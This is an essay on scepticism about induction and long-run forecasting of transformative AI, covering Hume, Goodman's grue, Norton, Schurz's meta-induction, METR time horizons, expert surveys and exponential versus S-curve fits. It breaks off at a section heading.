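# Scepticism about induction and futurism in forecasting long-run technological change

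## What the sceptic doubts, and which forecasts are in dispute

Scepticism about long-run technological forecasting is the view that nobody can reliably project technological trends decades ahead, and that forecasts of the far future therefore deserve little trust. Philosophers, historians, economists and some forecasters have held versions of it. Sceptics now mainly target forecasts of transformative AI. The research group Convergence Analysis loosely defined this in 2024 as AI capable of changing society at least as much as the industrial and agricultural revolutions did.

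Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A commuter whose bus has come at ten past eight every weekday this year makes an induction when she expects it at the same time tomorrow. Extrapolation is narrower. It continues a measured trend past the last data point by assuming a particular curve. Suppose a girl grows six centimetres a year from the age of four and is 138 cm tall on her tenth birthday. Extending that trend in a straight line makes her 228 cm tall at twenty-five. The measurements and arithmetic are correct, but the assumption that she would keep growing at the same rate is wrong.

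Futurism is the practice of describing the long-run future, usually of technology and society, for a public or a client. A consultant who tells a car maker how people will travel in 2060 is practising futurism, even if she doesn't call it that. An explicit forecast states a date, a quantity or a probability so that somebody can score it later, as in "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" rather than "the weather looks unsettled". A forecast's lead time is the number of years between when it is made and the date it is about.

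### Three separate doubts

Someone who distrusts a forecast for 2050 may be relying on any of three claims, and people often treat an argument for one as support for another.

Global scepticism is the claim that no inference from past to future is justified, even an everyday one such as expecting a bus to arrive. If this is right, a forecast of transformative AI by 2050 is unjustified, but so is the expectation that 2050 will look much like today, so global scepticism gives no reason to prefer late dates to early ones. No track record can settle whether global scepticism is right, because trusting a track record is itself an induction.

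Local sceptics accept that induction works for buses, tides and life insurance, but think it is unreliable for long-run technological change. They need to explain what makes technology different. Perhaps its trends change without warning, or depend on inventions that nobody can foresee, or provide too few comparable cases to learn from. Evidence can count for or against these explanations, and most of the serious dispute is about them.

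Another complaint is that futurists are bad at their job. Critics usually support this with a list of failed predictions, but such a list doesn't by itself show whether the forecasters did poor work in a field where good forecasting is possible, or whether even careful forecasters would have failed.

### Transformationalists and sceptics

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) sorts the parties to the AI debate by their assumptions about history rather than their technical opinions. Transformationalists think that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which the paper defines as AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks) is approaching and will change the condition of society. Sceptics doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak variety.

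Strong transformationalists consider the outcome inevitable. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was more certain that a runaway acceleration of technology would come than he was of the technical route to it, which he thought unimportant. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answers the objection that every technology eventually levels off. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, with growth that is almost exponential at first and flat later, but argues that successors take over with steeper curves and that together they produce steady exponential growth. Weak transformationalists treat the outcome as a matter of likelihood. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said it depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thought both conditions probable but neither guaranteed.

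A weak sceptic shares the ambition to predict long-run technology and disputes the rate or the model. Fisher and Severini's example is Theodore Modis, who holds that anything subject to competition has natural limits, so that S-curves describe it better than exponentials do. Modis makes forecasts of his own, and they can fail. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected the share of users to settle at around 72%; Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. (Modis had called his number notional.)

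A strong sceptic denies that anyone can make useful long-run technology forecasts, or at least that such forecasts deserve priority over shorter ones. Examples include the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years and expressed doubt about longer forecasts.

Neither sort of sceptic is a global sceptic. Modis fits curves to past data, as Kurzweil does, and Acemoglu's ten-year estimate is also an induction. Strong scepticism is a local scepticism that doubts forecasts beyond a certain lead time. Some philosophers of mind are also sceptics, such as John Searle, who argued that a non-biological intelligence may be impossible. His doubt is about machines, and it would stand even if technological trends were perfectly regular.

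Fisher and Severini conclude that the heavier burden of argument lies with the transformationalists, who must show that AGI is feasible, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology keeps growing exponentially. This seems fair against Vinge or Kurzweil. It has less force against someone who says "30% by 2035", because a probability of that size already allows for each of those assumptions being false. Fisher and Severini anticipate something like this reply, and answer that weak transformationalists absorb the convictions of the strong ones by relying on expert surveys. The complaint is reasonable for the poll that Bostrom used, which drew about 68% of its respondents from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run. Its even-odds date was 2040. But Convergence Analysis reports a date of 2047 from a far broader survey in 2023, which AI Impacts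 sent to researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Selection may well have moved the date, but apparently the date still falls in the first half of the century without it.

### Four kinds of AI forecast

The simplest kind extends a measured trend. Its best-known series is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

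1. METR assembles over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success test that a computer can run.
2. Skilled professionals attempt most of these tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times is the length of the task. For some tasks METR has to make do with estimates.
3. An AI agent (a model with tools and a program that lets it work in steps) makes six independent attempts at each task.
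4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One can write such a curve as $p(t)=1/(1+(t/h)^{\beta})$, where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $p=0.8$ gives the stricter 80% horizon, $h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta=1$.

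The human completion times behind the measure are closer to those of a new hire with no knowledge of the project than to those of an employee who knows it, and the tasks are cleaner than most paid work. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for eight hours or do a day of a particular employee's job. A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Since May 2026 METR has also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

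To get a date, a forecaster plots horizons against release dates, extends the line, and decides what horizon the milestone requires. METR prefers an exponential, though other curves through the same points lead to very different futures. For example, the first milestone of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for this from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

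By August the group doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight instead to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030. A sceptic who accepts exponential growth can therefore still dispute the date by two years if they distrust programmers' impressions of how much AI helps them.

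The second kind of forecast comes from models based on computing power. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then project when developers will be able to afford that much. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates the requirement from comparisons with biology, while the Direct Approach, from the research institute Epoch, uses scaling laws, the measured relation between computation and performance. The Direct Approach gives a median of 2036 on Epoch's default inputs, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Those inputs continue historical trends, and Epoch's staff don't offer the result as their considered view.

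Other forecasts come from asking people. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and found that their forecasts depended heavily on wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date was more than 60 years later. Crowd forecasts also change quickly. On Metaculus, where members of the public post probabilities, the date for a 50% chance of AGI moved from 2041 to 2031 in the year to February 2024, according to Convergence Analysis.

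The remaining kind of forecast is the scenario. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, narrates the arrival of superhuman AI in dated episodes. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working the story out in detail yields specific hypotheses. Each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story is right, and a story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only about a 35% chance. It is therefore a mistake to read a scenario as a single forecast, though its authors can still compare its dates with events one at a time.

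### How far apart the dates are

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys an expert panel whose dates are among the later ones. In April and May 2026, it asked for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 80% as the median expert's answer and, if the event happens, 2050 as the median year, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-run questions, said 2047.

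Readers can easily overlook the "if". Half of 80% is 40%, so these experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%, and their even-odds date without the condition falls in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from a group don't strictly multiply. The question also asks people to predict a future verdict of the panel. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute revised an earlier report after an error over this same framing.

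At the other end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also forecast a date for "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

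| Source | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, by the panel's majority verdict | It happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Left unclear at the time | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 (Halstead) |
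| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

Less than three months before the November shift, the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of the pace of progress that the forecasters now think they see below 4%. A METR report changed their minds most. It estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check it. The forecasters have also changed direction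 before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (FutureSearch, 2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

Not everyone who read the METR report changed their view as much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the report's measure. He argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is widening. In Fisher and Severini's terms, he is a weak sceptic who offers a rival trend. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts of the previous 18 months had underestimated the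 pace of progress.

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differences in what was being forecast rather than from disagreement. A research system inside one company can exist well before an affordable commercial product that beats professionals in every desk occupation. The panel also answered six months before the METR report, and the 2027 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress. But it would be surprising if these differences accounted for two decades. Even Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a model and most of their evidence, had forecasts two years apart in April, and in the comments on the August update the group conceded that their failure to converge was somewhat concerning.

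Strong scepticism counts against some of these dates more than others. Acemoglu's ten-year limit would rule out the panel's 2050 forecast but not the 2027 forecasts, whose lead time is about a year. To dispute the 2027 forecasts, a sceptic must either question the measure, the rate or the threshold that counts as success, as Naam does, or argue that calendar years are the wrong unit. The forecasters themselves expect AI to speed up its own development, so the trend could move beyond past experience within months.

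## The problem of induction and what it implies for trends

Everyone who predicts when transformative AI will arrive, whether in 2027 or 2050, relies on induction, which means inferring the future from the past. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies such inferences and could find no argument that did. Global scepticism starts from this problem.

### Hume's argument

Law (2012), in *Problem of Induction explained simply*, sets the problem at dawn. A scientist remarks that the sun has come up right on time, and her friend, a philosophy student, replies that there was no good reason to expect it. The scientist answers that it has risen every morning for millions of years. The student's side of the argument, adapted from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, goes like this:

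1. To infer from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, one must assume that nature is uniform, meaning that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. Only two kinds of argument could support that assumption: reasoning from ideas alone, as in mathematics, and reasoning from experience.
3. Reasoning from ideas alone establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. One can suppose without contradiction that nature will change tomorrow, so reasoning from ideas alone can't establish uniformity.
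5. Reasoning from experience goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it already assumes uniformity.
6. An argument can't support its own assumption, so experience can't establish uniformity either.
7. If no argument supports what an inference assumes, the inference is unjustified.
8. The expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow is therefore unjustified.

A scientist can explain the sunrise by the Earth's rotation and the laws that keep it turning, but all her evidence for those laws comes from the past too, so she is still relying on induction. Pointing out that induction has worked so far doesn't justify it either, because concluding that it will keep working is another induction. Someone who always expected the opposite of what had usually happened could defend her rule in the same way, by arguing that it has nearly always failed and so, by its own logic, should now start to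 succeed. Some philosophers accept the circular defence of induction anyway, because they think there is nothing more basic to justify it with. They concede that it won't persuade a doubter, and David Papineau, who defends it, said it was "not supposed to do very much".

Other philosophers reject the seventh premise. P. F. Strawson compared the demand for a justification of induction to asking whether a country's whole legal system is legal. We call a belief reasonable when it is in proportion to the evidence, just as we call an act legal when it conforms to the system. But Strawson allowed that whether induction will keep succeeding is a separate, factual question, and forecasters need an answer to that question.

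Hume still expected the sun to rise each day. He attributed this expectation to custom, a natural instinct that he thought might serve people better than slow reasoning. Some scholars, including Don Garrett and David Owen, doubt that he meant to call induction unjustified, and read him as describing how the mind works.

### Why the argument can't single out technology

The argument applies equally to past sunrises and to the decade-by-decade fall in the price of computing. A critic who expects the sun to rise tomorrow but doubts the computing forecast is a local sceptic, and needs some other argument.

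The problem of induction applies equally to forecasts of no change. "Nothing like AGI has ever existed, so it probably won't exist in 2050" and "the economy has never grown by 30% a year, so it won't" both assume that the future will resemble the past. People easily miss this assumption because expecting no change doesn't feel like making a forecast.

Probability theory doesn't solve Hume's problem, but it does show where the assumption of uniformity enters. Suppose someone draws balls from an urn of black and white balls, putting each one back. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every proportion of white balls as equally likely beforehand. It follows that after $w$ white balls in $N$ draws, the probability that the next is white is

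$$\frac{w+1}{N+2}.$$

After 90 white balls in 100 draws, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89, that the next ball will be white. After 100 white balls in 100 draws, it gives about 0.99. Suppose someone else treats all *sequences* of colours as equally likely. Of all the sequences of 101 draws, two begin with a hundred white balls, and they differ only in the last ball. This person therefore gives a probability of one half to another white ball, and would still do so after a million white balls in a row. Both people have seen the same draws and obey the same laws of probability, but only Laplace's starting assumption allows past draws to affect the prediction.

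The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, extend this result to machine learning. If all logically possible futures are equally likely, no learning algorithm can expect to do better than random guessing on yes-or-no predictions. Someone who really began from that assumption would give even odds to the next sunrise, and also to the next year of any trend. She would have no reason to lean towards stagnation. (A strict global sceptic would refuse to give odds at all.)

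### Grue, and a trend that stops in 2027

People who accept induction still have to decide which past patterns to project into the future. A woman of 39 has been under 40 on every birthday of her life, but this gives her no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. The future resembles the past in some respects and not in others, so the principle that nature is uniform is too vague to determine which patterns will continue.

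In 1955, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the difficulty with an invented word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain time $t$, or if it is blue and not first observed before $t$. Every emerald observed before $t$ is green, and therefore also grue. If "all observed emeralds are green" supports "all emeralds are green", then "all observed emeralds are grue" seems to support "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But emeralds first observed after $t$ would be green under the first conclusion and blue under the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* concludes that learning by induction requires a distinction between projectible predicates, such as "green", and non-projectible ones.

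One can build a technological version. Let $x(t)$ be some measure of performance in year $t$, and let $x_0$ be its value at the start of 2020. Here are two hypotheses:

- **A**, "it doubles yearly": $x(t)=x_0\cdot 2^{\,t-2020}$
- **B**, "it doubles yearly until 2027, then stops": $x(t)=x_0\cdot 2^{\,\min(t,\,2027)-2020}$

For 2030, A predicts 1,024 times the starting value and B predicts 128 times. For every date before 2027 they predict the same number, so any evidence $E$ from before 2027 is equally probable on both. Bayes' rule then gives

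$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The evidence leaves the odds between A and B exactly where they started, however many measurements people make and however precise they are. The same is true of a third hypothesis, on which the measure doubles yearly until 2027 and monthly from then on. (With real measurements the choice is wider still, because noise leaves room for curves that differ before 2027 as well.)

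Whether a description needs a date depends on the vocabulary, so mentioning a date is not enough reason to reject B. A language could have the verb "dobbles" for a quantity that doubles yearly before 2027 and stays level afterwards, and "lovels" for one that stays level before 2027 and doubles yearly afterwards. Its speakers would express B as "it always dobbles". To express A they would have to say "it dobbles until 2027 and then lovels", so A would look like the contrived one.

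Karl Popper's response to Hume's problem doesn't help us choose between A and B. Popper accepted that nobody can justify induction, but held that science doesn't use it, because scientists instead propose bold conjectures and try to refute them. Before 2027, however, any evidence that refutes A also refutes B, and someone deciding today whether to build a factory needs a reason to prefer one.

B differs from the emerald hypothesis because growth trends often end, sometimes abruptly, whereas nobody has ever seen a kind of gemstone change colour on a given date. B is odd only in naming 2027, and it would be sensible if someone could point to a shortage of electricity or money that would begin to limit growth that year. Applied to technology, Goodman's riddle is more than a classroom puzzle, because it is close to the real dispute over which regularities a forecaster may project.

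### Goodman's entrenchment

Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", meaning that people have used it in far more past projections. He thought that entrenchment makes a category the right one to project, rather than being a sign of some deeper fitness in the word.

A forecaster who follows Goodman should describe a trend in terms that people have long used for projecting, and should distrust a pattern that needs a new vocabulary. "Grows by a constant percentage each year" easily passes this test, since bankers and demographers have projected growth in those terms for centuries, while "dobbles" fails it. But "rises and then levels off" also passes, because it has a long history in biology and market research. Entrenchment therefore rules out B but does not settle the disagreement between Kurzweil and Modis about exponentials and S-curves.

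Goodman's theory also counts against new measures. Nobody had projected METR's time horizon before 2025, so its standing has to come from older measures. And it is hard to see why events should follow our habits of speech. Hume had already explained induction by custom, and Goodman's theory seems to specify the custom without showing that it leads to true predictions.

### Norton's material theory

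In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) says that philosophers were wrong to look for a general rule of induction, because the facts of each domain determine its inductive logic. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, also by Norton, gives the example of inferring from past snowy winters that future winters will be snowy too. An unchanging climate licenses this inference, though a freak warm winter may still occur, but if the climate is warming, nothing licenses it, however long the run of snowy winters has been.

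This explains why the girl's projected height of 228 cm at twenty-five was wrong. Her measurements up to the age of ten don't show that people stop growing after puberty.

Norton therefore requires a forecaster not only to show that a line fits, but also to say what has been producing the trend and give evidence that it will continue. For AI, the possible causes include spending on computing power, better chips and the work of researchers. The sceptic has the same duty. Every exponential ends, but that doesn't show that a trend will end in this decade rather than the next. The sceptic has to name a limit and say roughly when the trend will reach it.

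Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development can't justify that forecast from the past trend alone, because if they are right, the conditions behind the trend are about to change. They need separate evidence about how strongly AI's help feeds back into progress. Anyone who extends the old trend unchanged needs the same evidence, because they are assuming that the feedback will stay weak.

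On Norton's account, whether an inference is good depends on the facts, whatever people believe about them. A forecaster who relies on investment continuing infers badly if it stops, however sure she was. Her belief about investment is also an induction, which rests on facts about investors, which are themselves known by induction, and so on. Norton thinks such chains end harmlessly. Samir Okasha, who also denies that all inductions share one principle, suggests more cautiously that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle. Other philosophers think Hume's problem survives in this new form. The regress is still useful to a forecaster, because it replaces an argument about the shape of a curve with questions about budgets and power stations, on which there is other evidence.

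Norton also denies that probabilities suit every case. A low probability is a poor way to express ignorance, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to one. Suppose the evidence favours neither "AGI by 2050" nor "no AGI by 2050". Someone who expresses this lack of support by giving the first claim a probability of 1% must also assign 99% to the second, which the evidence supports just as little.

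### Schurz's meta-induction

Another approach is to ask which methods of prediction to follow, rather than which regularities will continue. It goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who thought Hume's argument unanswerable but compared induction to operating on a dying man. The surgeon can't promise that the operation will work, but if anything will save the man, it will. Reichenbach could show that if an event's frequency settles down in the long run, a person who keeps projecting the observed frequency will eventually get it right. He couldn't rule out that some other method, even a clairvoyant's, would do better.

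Gerhard Schurz replaces the claim about induction with a claim about choosing among methods. *Object-induction* projects patterns in events. *Meta-induction* looks at the past success of all the available methods, including non-inductive ones, and combines their predictions. In one version of Schurz's strategy, each of $m$ methods earns a score between 0 and 1 in every round. After $n$ rounds, method $i$ has a total score $S_i$ and receives the weight

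$$w_i=e^{\eta S_i},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n+1}}.$$

The meta-inductivist then predicts the weighted average of the methods' predictions. Suppose there are two methods, and after ten rounds one has scored 8 and the other 5. The better method gets about 89% of the weight. If its probability for an event is now 60% and the other method's is 20%, the meta-inductivist predicts 56%.

Schurz's optimality result, which builds on theorems from machine learning, is that in the long run this strategy does at least as well as the best available method. In the short run its average score falls behind the best by at most

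$$1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

The proof requires no assumptions about how nature behaves, so it holds in a chaotic world, in a world with genuine clairvoyants, and even against rivals who try to deceive the meta-inductivist.

The result doesn't show that any method is good. If every available forecaster is poor, the meta-inductivist will be about as poor as the best of them. The result also depends on the set of methods. Sterkenburg argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that holds for a growing pool of methods, and Schurz has since proved a version for pools that grow more slowly than exponentially.

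A more serious dispute concerns Schurz's step from meta-induction to ordinary induction. He argues that meta-induction is justified by proof, and that it recommends ordinary induction because ordinary induction has so far outperformed its non-inductive rivals. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, doubts that the justification for meta-induction extends to ordinary induction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the two strategies could diverge tomorrow if ordinary induction began to fail. At most, Schurz has justified relying on ordinary induction for the next prediction, and only if its record is so much better than its rivals' that meta-induction gives it almost all the weight.

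That is a severe restriction for long-run forecasting. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns the result of each round before making the next prediction. With two methods and a thousand daily weather forecasts, the bound is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a useful guarantee. With two methods and three successive thirty-year forecasts, it is about 0.85, which guarantees very little, and collecting the scores would take ninety years. The practices that meta-induction requires are still sensible: making forecasts that can be scored, keeping the scores, and including "no change" among the competing methods. But for forecasts decades ahead, the proof adds almost nothing to the usual advice to look at track records.

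Reichenbach's defence has a further weakness when money is at stake. He compared the inductive reasoner to a fisherman who casts a net in unknown waters because he is certain to catch nothing otherwise. Marc Lange replied that this assumes casting the net is free. A government that spends heavily because of a bad forecast may end up worse off than one that made no forecast and kept its options open.

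### "Futurists have always been wrong"

The most popular argument against long-run forecasts is that futurists have been wrong before and will therefore be wrong again. This is an induction from forecasts whose dates have passed to those whose dates haven't. A critic who relies on it can't also reject all induction, and so can't consistently cite Hume to dismiss a trend that has held for decades.

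A critic who cites failed forecasts can say that she is only borrowing the forecaster's standards. If induction is sound, the record of failure shows that forecasts are unreliable, and if it is unsound, forecasts had no justification to begin with. This is a valid attack on the forecaster's justification, provided that the record is as bad as the critic claims. But if induction is unsound, she can't say that the forecast will probably fail, or that life in 2050 will be much like life now. She can say so only if induction is sound, and then her case is as strong as the record supporting it.

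The sceptic's own induction, from futurists' past failures to their future ones, has to pass the tests she applies to other people's. "Futurist" covers novelists, consultants and people who fit curves to data, so she has to show that it is a projectible category. On Norton's account she also needs a fact that explains the failures and still holds. That fact might be that audiences reward drama, or that inventions are unforeseeable in principle. The first explanation would tell us little about forecasters whose predictions are scored, while the second would apply to everyone.

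Forecasts can also be wrong in either direction. If a forecast of 2040 is off by ten years, the event may come in 2030 as easily as in 2050. Todd found that most recent forecasts of AI progress had been too low. If past errors are a guide to future ones, as the critic argues, the next forecasts should be too low as well.

### Hume against the armchair

Hume's empiricism supports a narrower complaint about debates on AI than his scepticism does. "A superintelligent system would cause a catastrophe" is a claim about cause and effect. According to Hume, people learn what causes what from experience, not by inspecting their ideas. Nobody has experience of a superintelligent system, so a long chain of reasoning about one should leave us much less confident than it often does, however convincing each step seems. Hume similarly warned that in politics and trade, something is sure to happen that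 upsets an over-extended argument.

Tom Davidson's work on AI timelines is an obvious target for sceptics about induction. Davidson asked what probability of AGI would be reasonable for someone who went into isolation when AI research began and has since received only yearly figures for inputs such as researchers and computation, plus the news that AGI doesn't exist yet. A Humean will object that this leaves out the best evidence, which is how existing systems behave and how fast they are improving. Davidson listed this omission among his report's weaknesses.

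Humeans also argue from history that foresight fails, since no blacksmith in 1450 could have predicted the semiconductor. The economist Tyler Cowen takes a similar view of AI risk, which he calls radical agnosticism. Davidson draws a different conclusion from the same history. He points out that hunter-gatherers had no idea that empires were coming, and concludes that strange-sounding futures deserve consideration. The two conclusions are compatible, since the future may well be strange while any particular strange future remains unlikely. But the Humean argument is itself an induction from past failures of foresight, so it must meet the same requirements as any other induction.

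Defenders of AI forecasting reply that "knowledge comes from experience" doesn't settle how much experience is enough, or of what. AI forecasts do draw on observation. Someone who extends METR's measurements by a year is reasoning from systems that people have tested. The Humean objection is much stronger against claims about systems far beyond any that exist, because today's systems may not be similar enough to support any conclusions about them, and direct experience could settle that only after somebody had built one. The line between theory and observation is also less clear than the objection implies, since a detailed simulation is in a sense theory and can be more accurate than a crude experiment.

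Another reply is that Humean uncertainty counts against very low estimates as well as very high ones. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.5%, but thinks there is a more than 10% chance that future evidence will rightly move her above 5%. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The cases where she moves above 5% alone contribute more than $0.10\times0.05=0.005$, or 0.5%, so her estimates contradict each other.

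## Why the same data fit different futures

A forecast that a trend will keep doubling until 2027 and then stop seems contrived unless someone can explain why growth should stop that year. The sceptic can make the same point more naturally with an S-curve, because growth in populations, epidemics and sales often slows down, and an S-curve looks much like an exponential until the slowdown is well under way.

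### Exponentials and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage in every period. With a starting value $x_0$ and a growth rate $r$, its value at time $t$ is

$$x(t)=x_0e^{rt}.$$

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve,

$$x(t)=\frac{M}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}},$$

where $M$ is the ceiling and $t_0$ is the date of the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. (Here the curve runs over calendar time, not over the length of a task as in METR's success curves.) It comes from a simple rule of growth:

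$$\frac{dx}{dt}=rx\left(1-\frac{x}{M}\right).$$

While $x$ is tiny compared with $M$, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At the inflection point the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its original value.

The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with the S-curve that starts out along it and has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years from the inflection point | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall of the S-curve |
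|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 1.5% |
| −4 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 6% |
| −2 | 250 | 200 | 20% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| +2 | 4,000 | 800 | 80% |
| +4 | 16,000 | 941 | 94% |

The shortfall always equals the share of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached. Two years before the inflection point, the S-curve is at 20% of its ceiling, so it is 20% below the exponential. Perfect measurements would reveal that gap, but METR's 95% interval for a single model's time horizon often runs from about half the estimate to double it. One measurement could therefore barely reveal even the 50% shortfall at the inflection point. Several measurements help, but the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate from them, and a slightly slower exponential can fit the start of a slowdown.

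Estimating the ceiling is harder still. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons, partly because small changes in the data produce very different ceilings when all the data come from the left-hand side of the curve. Modis, who believes in S-curves, has reported much the same problem. He fitted one to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way.

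### Kurzweil's succession and Modis's ceiling

Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but denies that this stops the overall trend. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, spanning five successive technologies from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a sixth technology to take over. He attributed the trend to feedback, in which people use the products of each stage to create the next and put more money into whatever is improving.

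In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) replies that the envelope of a series of S-curves is itself S-shaped, so it also levels off. For example, the stable chemical elements were discovered in four phases over three centuries, and the Italian railway network grew in three waves. Both have an obvious limit, since there are only so many stable elements and only so much of Italy to cover with track. He and Kurzweil disagree about whether computing has such a limit and how far away it is.

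Modis also tries to calculate how much growth remains. By the time an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it, and he thinks nobody could then confuse the two. Growth that still looks exponential must therefore have at least another sevenfold increase ahead of it. To get a maximum, he argues that nothing below a tenth of its final size can have a serious effect on society, just as a seedling below a tenth of the tree's final height is vulnerable to rabbits. Anything that already has a serious effect can therefore grow about tenfold at most. The minimum follows from the S-curve equation, but his case against Kurzweil needs the maximum, which depends on the seedling analogy.

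Modis's method has had successes. He fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and projected a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths. By his account, the figures for the next ten years followed the curve. His internet projection did much worse. He thought that the United States had already levelled off at 72%, but Fisher and Severini report 92%. He also expected the European Union to stay close to 67% and the rest of the world to rise from 18% to 33% in ten years.

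Modis expected a new S-curve to begin after about a decade of slow growth. But if any renewed growth counts as a new S-curve, his forecast of levelling off can hardly fail. Kurzweil's forecast of continued growth is just as hard to refute, because he can treat any plateau as a pause between two technologies. Both forecasts are easier to test when they include numbers, and Kurzweil's numbers haven't been accurate either. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a post on the blog Letters from Prometheus, his own data show that the computing speed $1,000 bought in 2023 was about a hundredth of what he had projected.

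### Four curves through METR's measurements

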